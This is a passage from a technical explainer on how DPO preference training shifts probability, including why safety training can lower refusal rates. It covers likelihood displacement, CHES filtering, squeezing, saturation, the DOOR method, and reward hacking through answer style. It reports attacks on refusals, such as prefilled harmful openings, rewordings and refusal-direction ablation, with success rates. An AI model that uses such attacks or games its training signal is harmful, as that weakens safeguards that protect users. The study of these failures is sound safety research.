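| No | -1 | +0.25 | -0.08 |
| Never | -2 | -0.25 | -1.58 |

Each entry in the last column is the word's total score change minus the average over the three words, which is -0.67. The margin between No and Never grows at a rate of 1.5, so the loss decreases even though the chosen word, No, falls and its opposite, Yes, rises. With a hidden state of (0, 1), the effect through the output vectors would be four times as strong, and No would gain 0.67, while Yes would still gain 1.67.

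If the hidden state were fixed, training would change only the output vectors, and the chosen word could never lose probability. Razin and colleagues prove this for one pair of one-token answers. Their result agrees with the earlier finding that raising one token helps to lower the other when only the last layer is trainable.

There is less evidence that the two-dimensional picture holds in real models. Razin and colleagues split the difference vector for each pair of words into a part along the chosen word's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was always longer. When No was preferred over Never in Gemma-2B, that part had length 3.14 and the other had length 0.16. This helps to explain why unrelated words can gain probability. But the part at right angles was also longer when Yes was preferred over No, where the gains were harmless, so this measurement alone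 is not enough to distinguish harmless cases from catastrophic ones.

### The effect of other pairs

For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues also derive what a pair from another prompt does to the chosen answer. Its effect is proportional to the dot product of the two prompts' hidden states, which was positive for every two prompts they checked, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\alpha = [\text{same chosen answer}] - [\text{chosen here, rejected there}] + p_- - p_+$$

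Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The terms $p_-$ and $p_+$ are the probabilities on this prompt of the other pair's rejected and chosen answers.

If we treat each whole refusal as a single token, we can use the formula to compare stock refusals with varied ones. Suppose that, on this prompt, a refusal has a probability of 0.4 and the other pair's rejected harmful answer has a probability of 0.02. If the other pair's chosen answer is the same refusal, the coefficient is $1 + 0.02 - 0.4 = 0.62$, so the other pair raises that refusal's probability. If its chosen answer is a different refusal with a probability of 0.3, the coefficient is $0.02 - 0.3 = -0.28$, so the other pair lowers the first refusal's probability. A dataset of varied refusals can therefore reduce the probability of each particular refusal, but this displacement is benign because the probability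 moves to other refusals.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, the hidden state changes at every token, and the two answers soon have different hidden states. The rate of change of the chosen answer's log-probability then includes a dot product of hidden states for every pair of positions with one in each answer or both in the chosen answer. Each dot product has a coefficient between -2 and 2 that depends on how well the model predicts the tokens at those positions.

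Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of these coefficients were positive, so they replaced them all with 1. That leaves a much simpler quantity, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = u_+ \cdot u_- - \|u_+\|^2$$

Here $u_+$ is the sum of the hidden states at all positions of the chosen answer, and $u_-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The formula looks like the condition for a decline under DPO, with sums of hidden states in place of score vectors. Evaluating it takes less compute, since it needs one pass through the data and no gradients.

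To test the score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES for three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B). They took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. In every model, the change in the chosen answers' log-probability followed the ranking exactly, from a gain on the lowest-scoring set to the largest loss on the highest-scoring set. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and a comparison of only their final hidden states, did not predict the decline. CHES also predicted it on AlpacaFarm, another set of general preferences, and with IPO.

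Length accounts for some of this success. Dot products between hidden states are nearly always positive (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score, while a long chosen answer adds many negative ones. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a 20-token refusal chosen over a 300-token compliant answer would score $20 \times 300 - 20^2 = 5{,}600$. Swapping the two lengths would give a score of -84,000. Neither rival measure simply compared the answers' lengths, so the tests do not show how much CHES improves on that comparison.

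To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version of the score, which replaces the sums over tokens with averages. Both pairs in the extreme case then score 0. This avoids selecting pairs by length, but it may also hide a risk, since DPO is more likely to lower the refusal's probability when a short refusal is paired with a long compliant answer.

CHES filtering did less well in a later test of general quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) used CHES scores to discard part of UltraFeedback before DPO. DPO on all the pairs scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave 8.13 and 13.91, and keeping half gave 6.16 and 11.93. Some of the loss may come from having less data. Still, training on a pair can evidently teach the model something useful even when it lowers the probability of the chosen answer,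 which fits with displacement being mostly benign outside safety training.

### Training chat models to refuse

The main experiment on refusals used two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Razin and colleagues took a version of SORRY-Bench with 450 prompts, dropped 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled answers, and trained on 85% of the rest, or about 370 prompts. Each model generated its own pairs of answers, and over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. A judge model labelled each answer, and a refusal was always preferred to compliance. A reward model broke ties, but breaking them at random gave similar results.

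After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Some prompts that had produced two refusals before training produced harmful instructions afterwards, even though no training pair labelled compliance as preferred over refusal.

With a batch size of 32, an epoch on 370 pairs is only about 12 updates, but these updates were large. Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss over the epoch. For both models, this was 50 times the rate in the single-word experiments. Smaller updates might produce a smaller drop in probability.

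They then tried three changes to the training. The first added a supervised term to the loss, as CPO does. The second replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which human raters had labelled one answer a refusal and the other compliance. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
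|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | -59.2 | -48.1 | fell |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | -45.7 | -27.7 | rose |

These are changes for whole answers, averaged over the training set. In a 300-token answer, a fall of 59.2 makes each token about 18% less probable.

In the filtered runs, the chosen answers still lost a lot of log-probability, yet the models refused more often. A drop in the chosen answer's probability is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. Filtering seems to have changed where the probability went more than how much the chosen answers lost. Most of the pairs left after filtering probably matched a refusal against a compliant answer, since pairs with two answers of the same type tended to have higher scores.

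Filtering also changed the amount of training. Keeping 5% of the 370 pairs leaves about 18, which would not fill a single batch. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15%, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would help separate the effect of choosing good pairs from the effect of training on fewer.

The gold runs are similarly hard to compare with the others. Their learning rate was a fifth as high, because higher rates were unstable on that data, so gentler training may explain part of the difference. The runs with and without the supervised term are a cleaner comparison because they used the same pairs and learning rate. Adding the term prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which also adds a supervised term to a version of DPO, reports that this largely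 suppressed the decline in the chosen answer's probability, but it did not include a run without the term.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two compliant answers. The refusal rate dropped in both cases, about as much as with the full dataset. The result for two refusals is what the single-word experiments would suggest, where the two refusals correspond to No and Never and a harmful answer corresponds to Yes.

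The refusal rate dropped when both answers in the pair were compliant, which is harder to explain. By the same analogy, training a model to prefer one harmful answer to another should move probability towards refusing, the opposite of both. The theory for longer answers does not predict whether refusals gain or lose probability, because the coefficients for answers outside the pair can have either sign, and Razin and colleagues leave open which answers gain in general.

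### The squeezing effect

A different account concentrates on the push against the rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked where the probability goes when every answer they measure is losing it. They studied what happens to the probabilities at one position when training lowers a single token $y$ and leaves the hidden state fixed. A step of size $a$ changes the score of each token $i$ by

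$$\Delta\,\text{score}_i = a\,\big(p_i - [i = y]\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's current probability and the bracket is 1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. Every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has. The most likely one gets the largest boost, and because the probabilities must still add up to one, less likely tokens can lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses and that the most likely of the others always gains.

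Suppose a model usually complies, and the first word of its answer is "The" with probability 0.70, "I" with 0.20, "To" with 0.09 and "Sure" with 0.01. Refusals begin with "I", as in the Llama model discussed earlier, and the rejected answer begins with "Sure". The table shows the result of one step with $a = 1$, first with only the push against "Sure" and then with an equal push in favour of "I" added.

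| First word | Before | Lower "Sure" | Lower "Sure" and raise "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| To | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Sure | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the third column, the probability of "Sure" falls by less than 0.01, while "I" loses about 0.06 and "The" gains 0.10. Here, pushing down a word the model would hardly ever have used makes the model more likely to comply. If the starting probabilities of "The" and "I" were swapped, the same push would raise "I" from 0.70 to 0.80 and make the model more likely to refuse.

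Squeezing is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable and the model strongly favours one alternative. If the rejected token is the likely one, the probability it loses is spread more widely. In the example, lowering the probability of "The" would raise the probabilities of all three other words. Ren and Sutherland use this difference to explain why DPO often works better with on-policy pairs, whose rejected answers start out more probable.

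To look for squeezing in language models, researchers trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of both answers in the pair, answers to other questions and random strings of words. All of these lost probability after the early part of DPO. But the log-probability of whichever token was most likely at each position of the chosen answer, summed over all positions, rose from -113 to -63 over eight epochs.

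The rise shows that the models' predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't show which answer gained probability, because the most likely tokens at each position in someone else's text may not form an answer the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

They also tested a remedy, which was to include the rejected answers in SFT and then run DPO as usual. If squeezing comes from pushing down improbable answers, making those answers probable first should weaken it. The resulting model's predictions were less concentrated than those of a model trained the ordinary way. After four epochs of DPO, its answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. The remedy is unattractive for refusal training because it would teach the model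 to write the harmful answers before teaching it not to.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduces squeezing in a simple classifier, so the effect does not depend on language or on DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it in models that take both images and text, and ties it to rejected answers that the model can already identify as bad. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that machine unlearning and some kinds of reinforcement learning also lower the probability of some answers, so squeezing could occur there too.

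### Where the two accounts conflict

Razin and colleagues object to the squeezing explanation using the case in the last column of the table on first words. Ren and Sutherland analyse only the push against the rejected token, but DPO also pushes the chosen one up. When both tokens follow exactly the same text and the hidden state is fixed, the two pushes cancel for every other token. The scores of "The" and "To" do not change, and they lose probability only because "I" gains more than "Sure" loses. The chosen answer cannot lose probability in that setting, so squeezing alone cannot explain its decline.

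Ren and Sutherland accept the point about identical contexts, but reply that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. In real pairs, the contexts differ at every position after the first word on which the answers disagree.

This matters for refusals because the first few words often decide whether the model refuses or complies. When a refusal is paired with a harmful answer that begins "Sure, here are the", both answers have the same context at the first word, so squeezing should be weak there. After "Sure, here are the", the most likely next word almost certainly continues the harmful answer. Squeezing there mostly moves probability from one way of complying to another and has little direct effect on how often the model refuses. This is an inference from the formulas, and neither paper measured squeezing at each position in refusals.

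With that reservation, the two accounts suggest that the outcome depends on the model and the pair. The table applies the reasoning about output vectors to whole answers by analogy.

| Model | Pair | Gains by direction of the difference | Gains by squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually refuses | refusal over refusal | harmful answers can gain | its usual refusals |
| Usually refuses | refusal over harmful answer | refusals | its usual refusals |
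| Usually complies | refusal over harmful answer | refusals | its usual compliant answers |
| Usually complies | compliance over compliance | refusals can gain | its usual compliant answers |

When both answers in a pair are refusals, the difference between them contains little of what they share, which is that they decline. Training on that difference therefore does not particularly favour other refusals, and harmful answers may gain probability. Squeezing, which moves lost probability to the model's most likely answer, should protect a model that already refuses, because its most likely answer to a harmful prompt is another refusal. The large drop in refusal rates after training on two-refusal pairs is therefore evidence against squeezing as the main cause there.

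The drop after training on two compliant answers fits squeezing better. If a model complied twice with a prompt, its most likely answers to that prompt are probably compliant, and squeezing would make those answers even more likely. Some of that change could carry over to other prompts. Both effects may occur, in different pairs. Or neither may be needed to explain the drop, because large updates on almost any data may make models of this kind refuse less. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which SFT on apparently harmless data had this effect. Training at the same learning rate with a supervised term did not reduce refusals, but that term also taught refusals directly, so the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

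Under both accounts, a model that already refuses should refuse more often after training on pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer. The accounts differ on a model that usually complies, the case that matters most to a developer starting refusal training from scratch. Razin and colleagues did not test this case, because both of their chat models refused most harmful prompts from the start.

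Two further papers support the more basic claim that the answers in the preference pairs lose probability, though they do not identify which answers gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a shift towards answers unlike those in the training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* shows theoretically that the way DPO penalises departures from the reference model tends to lower the probability of all answers in the training data. The penalty is an average of a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. For DPO, $f(t) = t \log t$, which is lowest at $t \approx 0.37$. Under mild conditions, a loss whose $f$ reaches its minimum at a value of $t$ below 1 should reduce the probability of every answer in the training data, and this is more likely the lower that value is.

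### How far the refusal result extends

Razin and colleagues observed the drop in refusal rates in two 2024 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, using about 370 training prompts from one benchmark. They do not claim that it happens in every setting. They also did not measure helpfulness, so it is unclear whether the filtered models became better at recognising harmful requests or refused more requests of every kind.

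*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two chatbots, reduced refusal of harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points overall compared with the same models after SFT. Refusal fell by 1.6 points on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and by 15.5 points on the unsafe half of XSTest. In versions that had seen safety-related text at the end of pretraining, it fell by 6.8 points overall. The users were not voting to teach refusals, and some may have preferred the answer that complied, so the votes themselves may have taught the models to refuse less often. The result shows that DPO can weaken refusals, but it does not establish that displacement is the reason.

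*MCP Safety Training* (2025) found the opposite when it used 4,410 pairs to train models to refuse requests that look innocent but would misuse external tools, such as programs that read or change a user's files. Refusals became more common in most of the models, though they were still poor by the strictest of three measures. So DPO on refusals does not reliably make models less safe. The damage that Razin and colleagues found may depend heavily on how many pairs contain two answers of the same type.

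## Pairs that set a refusal against a harmful answer

The drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found came from training on data in which most pairs contained two refusals. The standard safety pair, a refusal preferred over a harmful answer, should be less likely to cause such a drop, but public datasets contain fewer of these pairs than their labels suggest. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a judge model to check about 93,000 pairs from two widely used datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the less harmful of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Roughly 11,000 of the pairs checked had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

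Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO teaches refusal poorly even when the pairs are clean. They say it stops reinforcing the refusal once the margin has grown, suppresses the harmful answer more than it strengthens the refusal, and does not penalise answers outside the pair. Some of these claims hold better than others, and the first depends heavily on a setting that trainers choose.

### When the weight runs out

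The paper misprints some of its gradient formulas, but the correct weight on both answers is the $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$ from the earlier section on gradients. With each score vector written out token by token, the direction of training is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\Big]$$

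*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the same token-by-token form for a refusal and a harmful answer. A single factor, $\sigma(-\beta M)$, multiplies the term for every token in both answers, where $M$ is the margin summed over all of those tokens. When this factor is close to zero, the pair has saturated and has little further effect on the model during training.

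| Margin gained | Factor at $\beta = 0.5$ | Factor at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.0000003 | 0.047 |
| 60 | below $10^{-12}$ | 0.0025 |

Zhao and colleagues trained with $\beta$ at 0.5, at which a pair with a margin of 10 has almost no influence on training. Razin and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, at which a pair with the same margin still has more than half its starting influence.

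A margin of 10 is small when spread over a whole answer. If the refusal's probability stays the same and the entire margin comes from a 300-token harmful answer, each harmful token need only become about 3% less probable. The exact text is then 22,000 times less likely than before, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the pair has saturated, but a model that had begun the answer could continue it almost as easily as before. The loss would be the same if the whole drop came at the first token.

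A lower $\beta$ postpones saturation, up to a point. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models a run as stalling once the weight falls below some threshold $\tau$. Setting $\beta\sigma(-\beta M) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$M_{\text{stall}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

With $\tau$ at 0.001, a pair's margin stops growing at about 12 if $\beta$ is 0.5, 46 if it is 0.1 and 220 if it is 0.01. The weight starts at $\beta/2$, so if $\beta$ is 0.002 or less, the pair starts at or below the threshold and its margin never grows. These margins are idealised ceilings for a single pair. In practice, if every pair's weight shrinks together, AdamW's rescaling undoes much of the shrinkage. Saturation then mostly shifts influence from the pairs the model already separates to those it does not.

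Long runs saturate even with $\beta$ at 0.1. In the GPT-2 run described earlier, the average gap between the answers had widened by 42 by epoch 100 and by 117 by epoch 1,000. At that $\beta$, these gaps give factors of 0.014 and 0.000008. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* links this saturation to easy pairs dropping out of the gradient. Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with $\beta$ at 0.1 and measured how far DPO had lowered the log-probability of each token of the harmful answers in held-out pairs. Between positions 20 and 100, the average fall was 3.3 per token, or more than 260 in total. That implies a factor of practically zero unless the refusal's log-probability fell nearly as far.

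They also tried a three-stage training scheme that reverses saturation. Each stage uses harder pairs than the last, and before each new stage the current model replaces the reference model, which sets $M$ back to 0 and the factor back to 0.5. The gap on held-out pairs jumped at each replacement and ended about 2.5 times as wide as under ordinary DPO. Each new stage also brings new pairs, so the jump is not all due to the reset. Two of their simpler schemes give a cleaner comparison, because both run from easy to hard pairs but only one uses resets. When an attacker had written the start of the harmful answer, resets lowered attack success on Qwen3-8B from 59.3% to 43.0%, but made almost no difference on LLaMA-3-8B (36.3% and 36.9%) or Yi-1.5-9B (26.8% and 24.9%). Saturation seems to limit some models much more than others.

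*Gradient-Gated DPO* points out that saturation weakens the gradient on both answers. This cuts short any gain in the refusal's probability, but it also limits any decline. If the refusal was losing probability, a trainer who keeps the gradient weight high would make the decline worse.

### Which answer moves more

The second premise is that DPO lowers the harmful answer's probability more than it raises the refusal's. One argument for this uses the slope of the loss with respect to an answer's probability instead of its log-probability. That slope is the common weight divided by the probability, so it is steeper for the less probable answer. *Rethinking DPO* argues similarly that the logarithm magnifies the effect of the rejected answer, and adds that the loss can keep falling as that answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer.

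We can conclude little from the slope alone, because training adjusts the parameters, not the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is the probability times the score vector. That probability cancels the inverse probability in the slope, which leaves the equal weights in the equation above.

A better argument is that a probability cannot exceed 1. The six-token refusal in the first worked example had a probability of about 0.11, or a log-probability of -2.2, so training can raise its log-probability by at most 2.2. For the margin to reach 10, the harmful answer's log-probability must fall by at least 7.8, and for the margin to reach 60, it must fall by at least 57.8. So once a model readily gives a stock refusal, nearly all further reduction in the loss has to come from making the harmful answer less likely. The same would be true of any short,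 likely answer, such as a fixed greeting.

A long refusal that the model being trained didn't write may start at a log-probability of -200, which leaves it plenty of room to rise. The refusals in Razin's "gold" pairs, for example, rose by far more than 2.2. The second premise therefore describes on-policy stock refusals better than off-policy refusals that include an explanation.

### Harmful answers that no pair contains

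The third premise is true of the formula, as run B of the invented example showed. The SFT loss also has no term for harmful answers outside the pair, but it limits them indirectly. If SFT raises the probability of the chosen refusal from 0.4 to 0.9, harmful answers can have at most 0.1 in total. DPO sets no such limit because it doesn't require the refusal to reach any particular probability. SFT's limit is weaker for long refusals, since no single one has much of the total probability. SFT then has to limit harmful answers token by token, mainly at the early words that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

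Training can make other harmful answers less likely even if the loss doesn't penalise them, because lowering the probability of one set of bomb-making instructions changes parameters that the model uses for all the others. Kumar and colleagues give some evidence that this effect is large. They started with models that complied with most harmful requests because someone had already removed their refusals, and trained them with DPO on the cleaned pairs. They then tested the models on three sets of harmful prompts from other sources.

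| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 90.0% to 93.8% | 15.6% to 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.3% to 94.4% | 33.3% to 45.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.1% to 74.3% | 2.1% to 17.8% |

Most of these answers disappeared, although none had been in a training pair. The two accounts of displacement also made different predictions for this case. Squeezing predicted that the model's usual compliant answers would become more likely, but they became much less likely. This favours the account based on the difference between the two answers, at least for clean pairs. On Qwen3-8B, however, a third or more of the answers remained harmful, which gives the third premise some support.

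### Separating the two objectives

The alternative that Zhao and colleagues propose is DOOR, short for dual-objective optimization for refusal. It splits the DPO loss into a term that trains the refusal directly and another that suppresses the harmful answer. In outline, for one pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) - c\,\log\sigma(-\beta z_-)$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal, except that the refusal follows the opening of the harmful answer, $y^-_{<k}$. This trains the model to break off and decline after it has begun to comply. If the opening is empty, the term is ordinary SFT. The second term comes from research on unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. As before, $z_-$ is the harmful answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $c$ is a constant that balances the terms.

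In the notation of the earlier section on gradients, the chosen weight is now 1 and the rejected weight is $c\beta\sigma(\beta z_-)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the harmful answer has lost 10 units of log-probability. The factor $\sigma(\beta z_-)$ on the suppression term has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0067, as it would in DPO, but the weight on the refusal is still 1. The refusal term's gradient shrinks only as the refusal's tokens approach a probability of 1, when the model has nothing left to learn from them. This addresses the first premise, and the direct push on the refusal addresses part of the second. The third is only partly addressed, since the suppression term still applies to a single harmful answer.

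The score vectors in the two terms are also taken in different contexts, the refusal's after a harmful opening and the harmful answer's directly after the prompt. The condition under which the chosen answer's probability falls therefore needs to be modified for these pairs.

The weighted version, W-DOOR, gives each refusal token its own weight:

$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^-_{<k}, y^+_{<t})$$

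The weights come from a token-level reward and are larger for tokens that matter more to refusing. In "I can't help with that", the words that make it a refusal should ideally get a large weight, and "with", which follows almost automatically, a small one. Plain SFT weights them equally. The weighting matters most for long refusals, where much of the text is courtesy or explanation.

### Results on Llama and Gemma

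Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 safety pairs for 10 epochs, then tested them with several kinds of attack. In one, the attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it. Others add distracting text to the request or build up to it over several turns of conversation. Llama's results on the first kind of attack are below.

| Training | Attack success rate | Reduction from the original |
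|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.547 | |
| DPO | 0.210 | 62% |
| SFT | 0.071 | 87% |
| DOOR | 0.055 | 90% |

DPO did a good deal to teach refusal. But SFT left only a third as many successful attacks as DPO, and DOOR improved on SFT by just 0.016. In this test, nearly all of DOOR's advantage over DPO comes from training directly on the refusal, and very little comes from separately suppressing harmful answers.

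The high $\beta$ doesn't seem to be the only reason for DPO's weakness here. In the ordinary DPO runs by Kumar and colleagues, which used a $\beta$ of 0.1, many openings of this kind also worked, with success rates of 41.6% on LLaMA-3-8B, 60.0% on Qwen3-8B and 34.2% on Yi-1.5-9B. Those models started out complying with nearly everything, so the size of these rates can't be compared with Zhao's.

An attack that supplies the start of the answer also resembles DOOR's training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* found that training on harmful openings sharply reduced the success of attacks that used such openings, but transferred poorly when harmful text appeared at random points in an answer. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) independently reran W-DOOR on Gemma-2-2B with the original settings and likewise found smaller gains on attacks it had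 not been trained for.

| Test of Gemma-2-2B | Original | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ways of rewording harmful requests, average success | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Removing an internal "refusal direction", harm score | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Switching off safety-related neurons, first method, harm score | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Switching off safety-related neurons, second method, harm score | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 2% | 9% |
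| HellaSwag accuracy | 60.3% | 64.9% |

The harm scores run from 0 to 1 and average a judge's ratings of how useful the harmful answers were. Three of the attacks alter the model itself, which W-DOOR was not designed to withstand. The rewording attacks are a fairer test, and W-DOOR reduced their successes by only about a seventh. The score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, rose, so the training did not visibly damage general ability.

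Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran plain DPO on the same model, as one of the controls for their method. It lowered the harm score of the first neuron attack to 0.52, compared with 0.62 for W-DOOR, and the resulting model refused 7% of the harmless prompts. The DPO run used different data, including harmless XSTest prompts, and its safety pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the chosen answers are unsafe. The results therefore don't compare the two losses directly, but they do mean that DOOR's advantage over DPO may not extend to every kind of attack.

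The effect on harmless requests is harder to establish. Zhao and colleagues report refusal rates near 0.41 on XSTest, but these probably don't measure over-refusal alone, because the test may have included unsafe prompts. Their appendix describes it as 350 safe prompts, whereas Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe and 200 unsafe ones. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that the untrained Llama refused only 5% of the safe prompts they held out. A model that refused 5% of the 250 safe prompts and 86% of the 200 unsafe ones would have a combined rate of 0.41. If the published figures mix both kinds, an increase could mean more over-refusal or better recognition of harmful requests. The rise from 2% to 9% on Gemma is easier to interpret, though it amounts to seven more refusals on 100 prompts.

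### From the prompt, or after a harmful opening

Zhao and colleagues support their case by measuring the trained models, where refusal tokens were less probable after DPO than in the original model. Taken alone, this looks like another case of the chosen response becoming less probable, and it appears to contradict Razin and colleagues, who found that training on gold pairs raised the log-probability of the refusals in both of their models.

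Razin and colleagues measured the log-probability of the refusal straight after the prompt, $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, while Zhao and colleagues measured that of refusal tokens after a harmful opening, $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k})$. On an ordinary safety pair, DPO pushes the first quantity up directly, but its loss doesn't include the second. In the training data, a harmful opening is always followed by more of the harmful answer, and DPO only trains the model to make that next token less likely.

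Suppose that after a harmful opening, the next token in the rejected answer has probability 0.30, another harmful continuation has 0.65, and "I", which would begin a refusal, has 0.05. Under the squeezing formula, one step of size 1 against the rejected token, with the model's internal state held fixed, changes these to 0.10, 0.86 and 0.04. The refusal loses a little over a quarter of its probability, although the step targeted only the rejected token, and the other harmful continuation becomes more probable. The same step can also make the refusal more probable directly after the prompt. Squeezing was weak at the first word because both answers shared the same context, which they no longer do after the harmful opening.

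If this is what happened, DPO made the model more likely to refuse at the start and less likely to recover once it had begun to comply. That would be a narrower fault than failing to learn refusals, and it is relevant to the later question of why refusals concentrate in the first few words. It doesn't explain why attacks with a harmful opening succeeded less often after DPO (0.210 against 0.547) even though refusal tokens became rarer in that position. The model must often have stopped being harmful without using those tokens, perhaps by declining in other words, changing the subject or losing coherence.

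But the experiments also differ in their training settings and the sources of their harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues trained for 10 epochs with $\beta$ at 0.5, while Razin and colleagues trained for one epoch with $\beta$ at 0.1. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the rise of 24.9 that Razin's refusals showed in Llama would by itself have cut the factor to about 0.000004, so a model trained that way would probably have stopped well short of that rise. Refusals in Zhao's DPO models may have fallen after the prompt as well.

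One could test this by measuring the probability of the same set of refusals under a single DPO model and its reference, first straight after the prompt and then after 1, 5, 10 and 25 tokens of a harmful answer. If the refusals gained probability after the prompt but lost it after the harmful openings, the disagreement would come from where the refusals were measured. If they lost probability in both places, the cause would lie in the training, and repeating the run at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and for one epoch would show whether saturation or length of training was responsible. One would also need to sample full answers at each point, because probability lost by one set of refusals could have shifted to other refusals.

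## Reward hacking through the source and style of the answers

The two answers in a training pair usually differ in more than whether they refuse. If GPT-4o wrote every refusal and a smaller model wrote every harmful answer, training could lower the loss by teaching the smaller model either to refuse or to write like GPT-4o. The second outcome would be reward hacking, which means lowering the loss through differences between chosen and rejected answers that the trainer did not intend to teach.

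### When the margin is the reward

In the older two-stage procedure, a language model could exploit flaws in a separate reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models wrongly learn to score highly. DPO has no separate reward model. The difference in reward between the two answers of a pair is $\beta M$, so anything that widens the margin counts as reward.

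Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified model whose log-probability for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Core features determine which answer is really better. Spurious features only happen to accompany the better answer in the training data. With one feature of each kind, the margin is

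$$M = v_c\,\Delta_c + v_s\,\Delta_s$$

Here $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ are the chosen answer's core and spurious features minus the rejected answer's, and $v_c$ and $v_s$ are the changes in the two weights since training began. The loss depends only on the sum.

Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, so $\Delta_c = 1$, and that the answers differ three times as much in style, so $\Delta_s = 3$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature difference. When the margin reaches 10, $v_c$ is 1 and $v_s$ is 3, so style supplies 9 of the 10 units. If the trained model then chooses between a refusal and a harmful answer in the same style, the odds of refusing are only 2.7 times what they were before training, whereas a margin of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The odds of a harmful answer in the style of the chosen answers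 over a refusal in the style of the rejected ones have risen by a factor of about 3,000.

A spurious feature can enter the margin because it differs on average between chosen and rejected answers. It can also enter when the average difference is zero, if it is correlated with the core feature across pairs. Both causes come from the kind of data used, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. The problem also arises outside refusals. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies the same analysis to training that teaches a model new facts.

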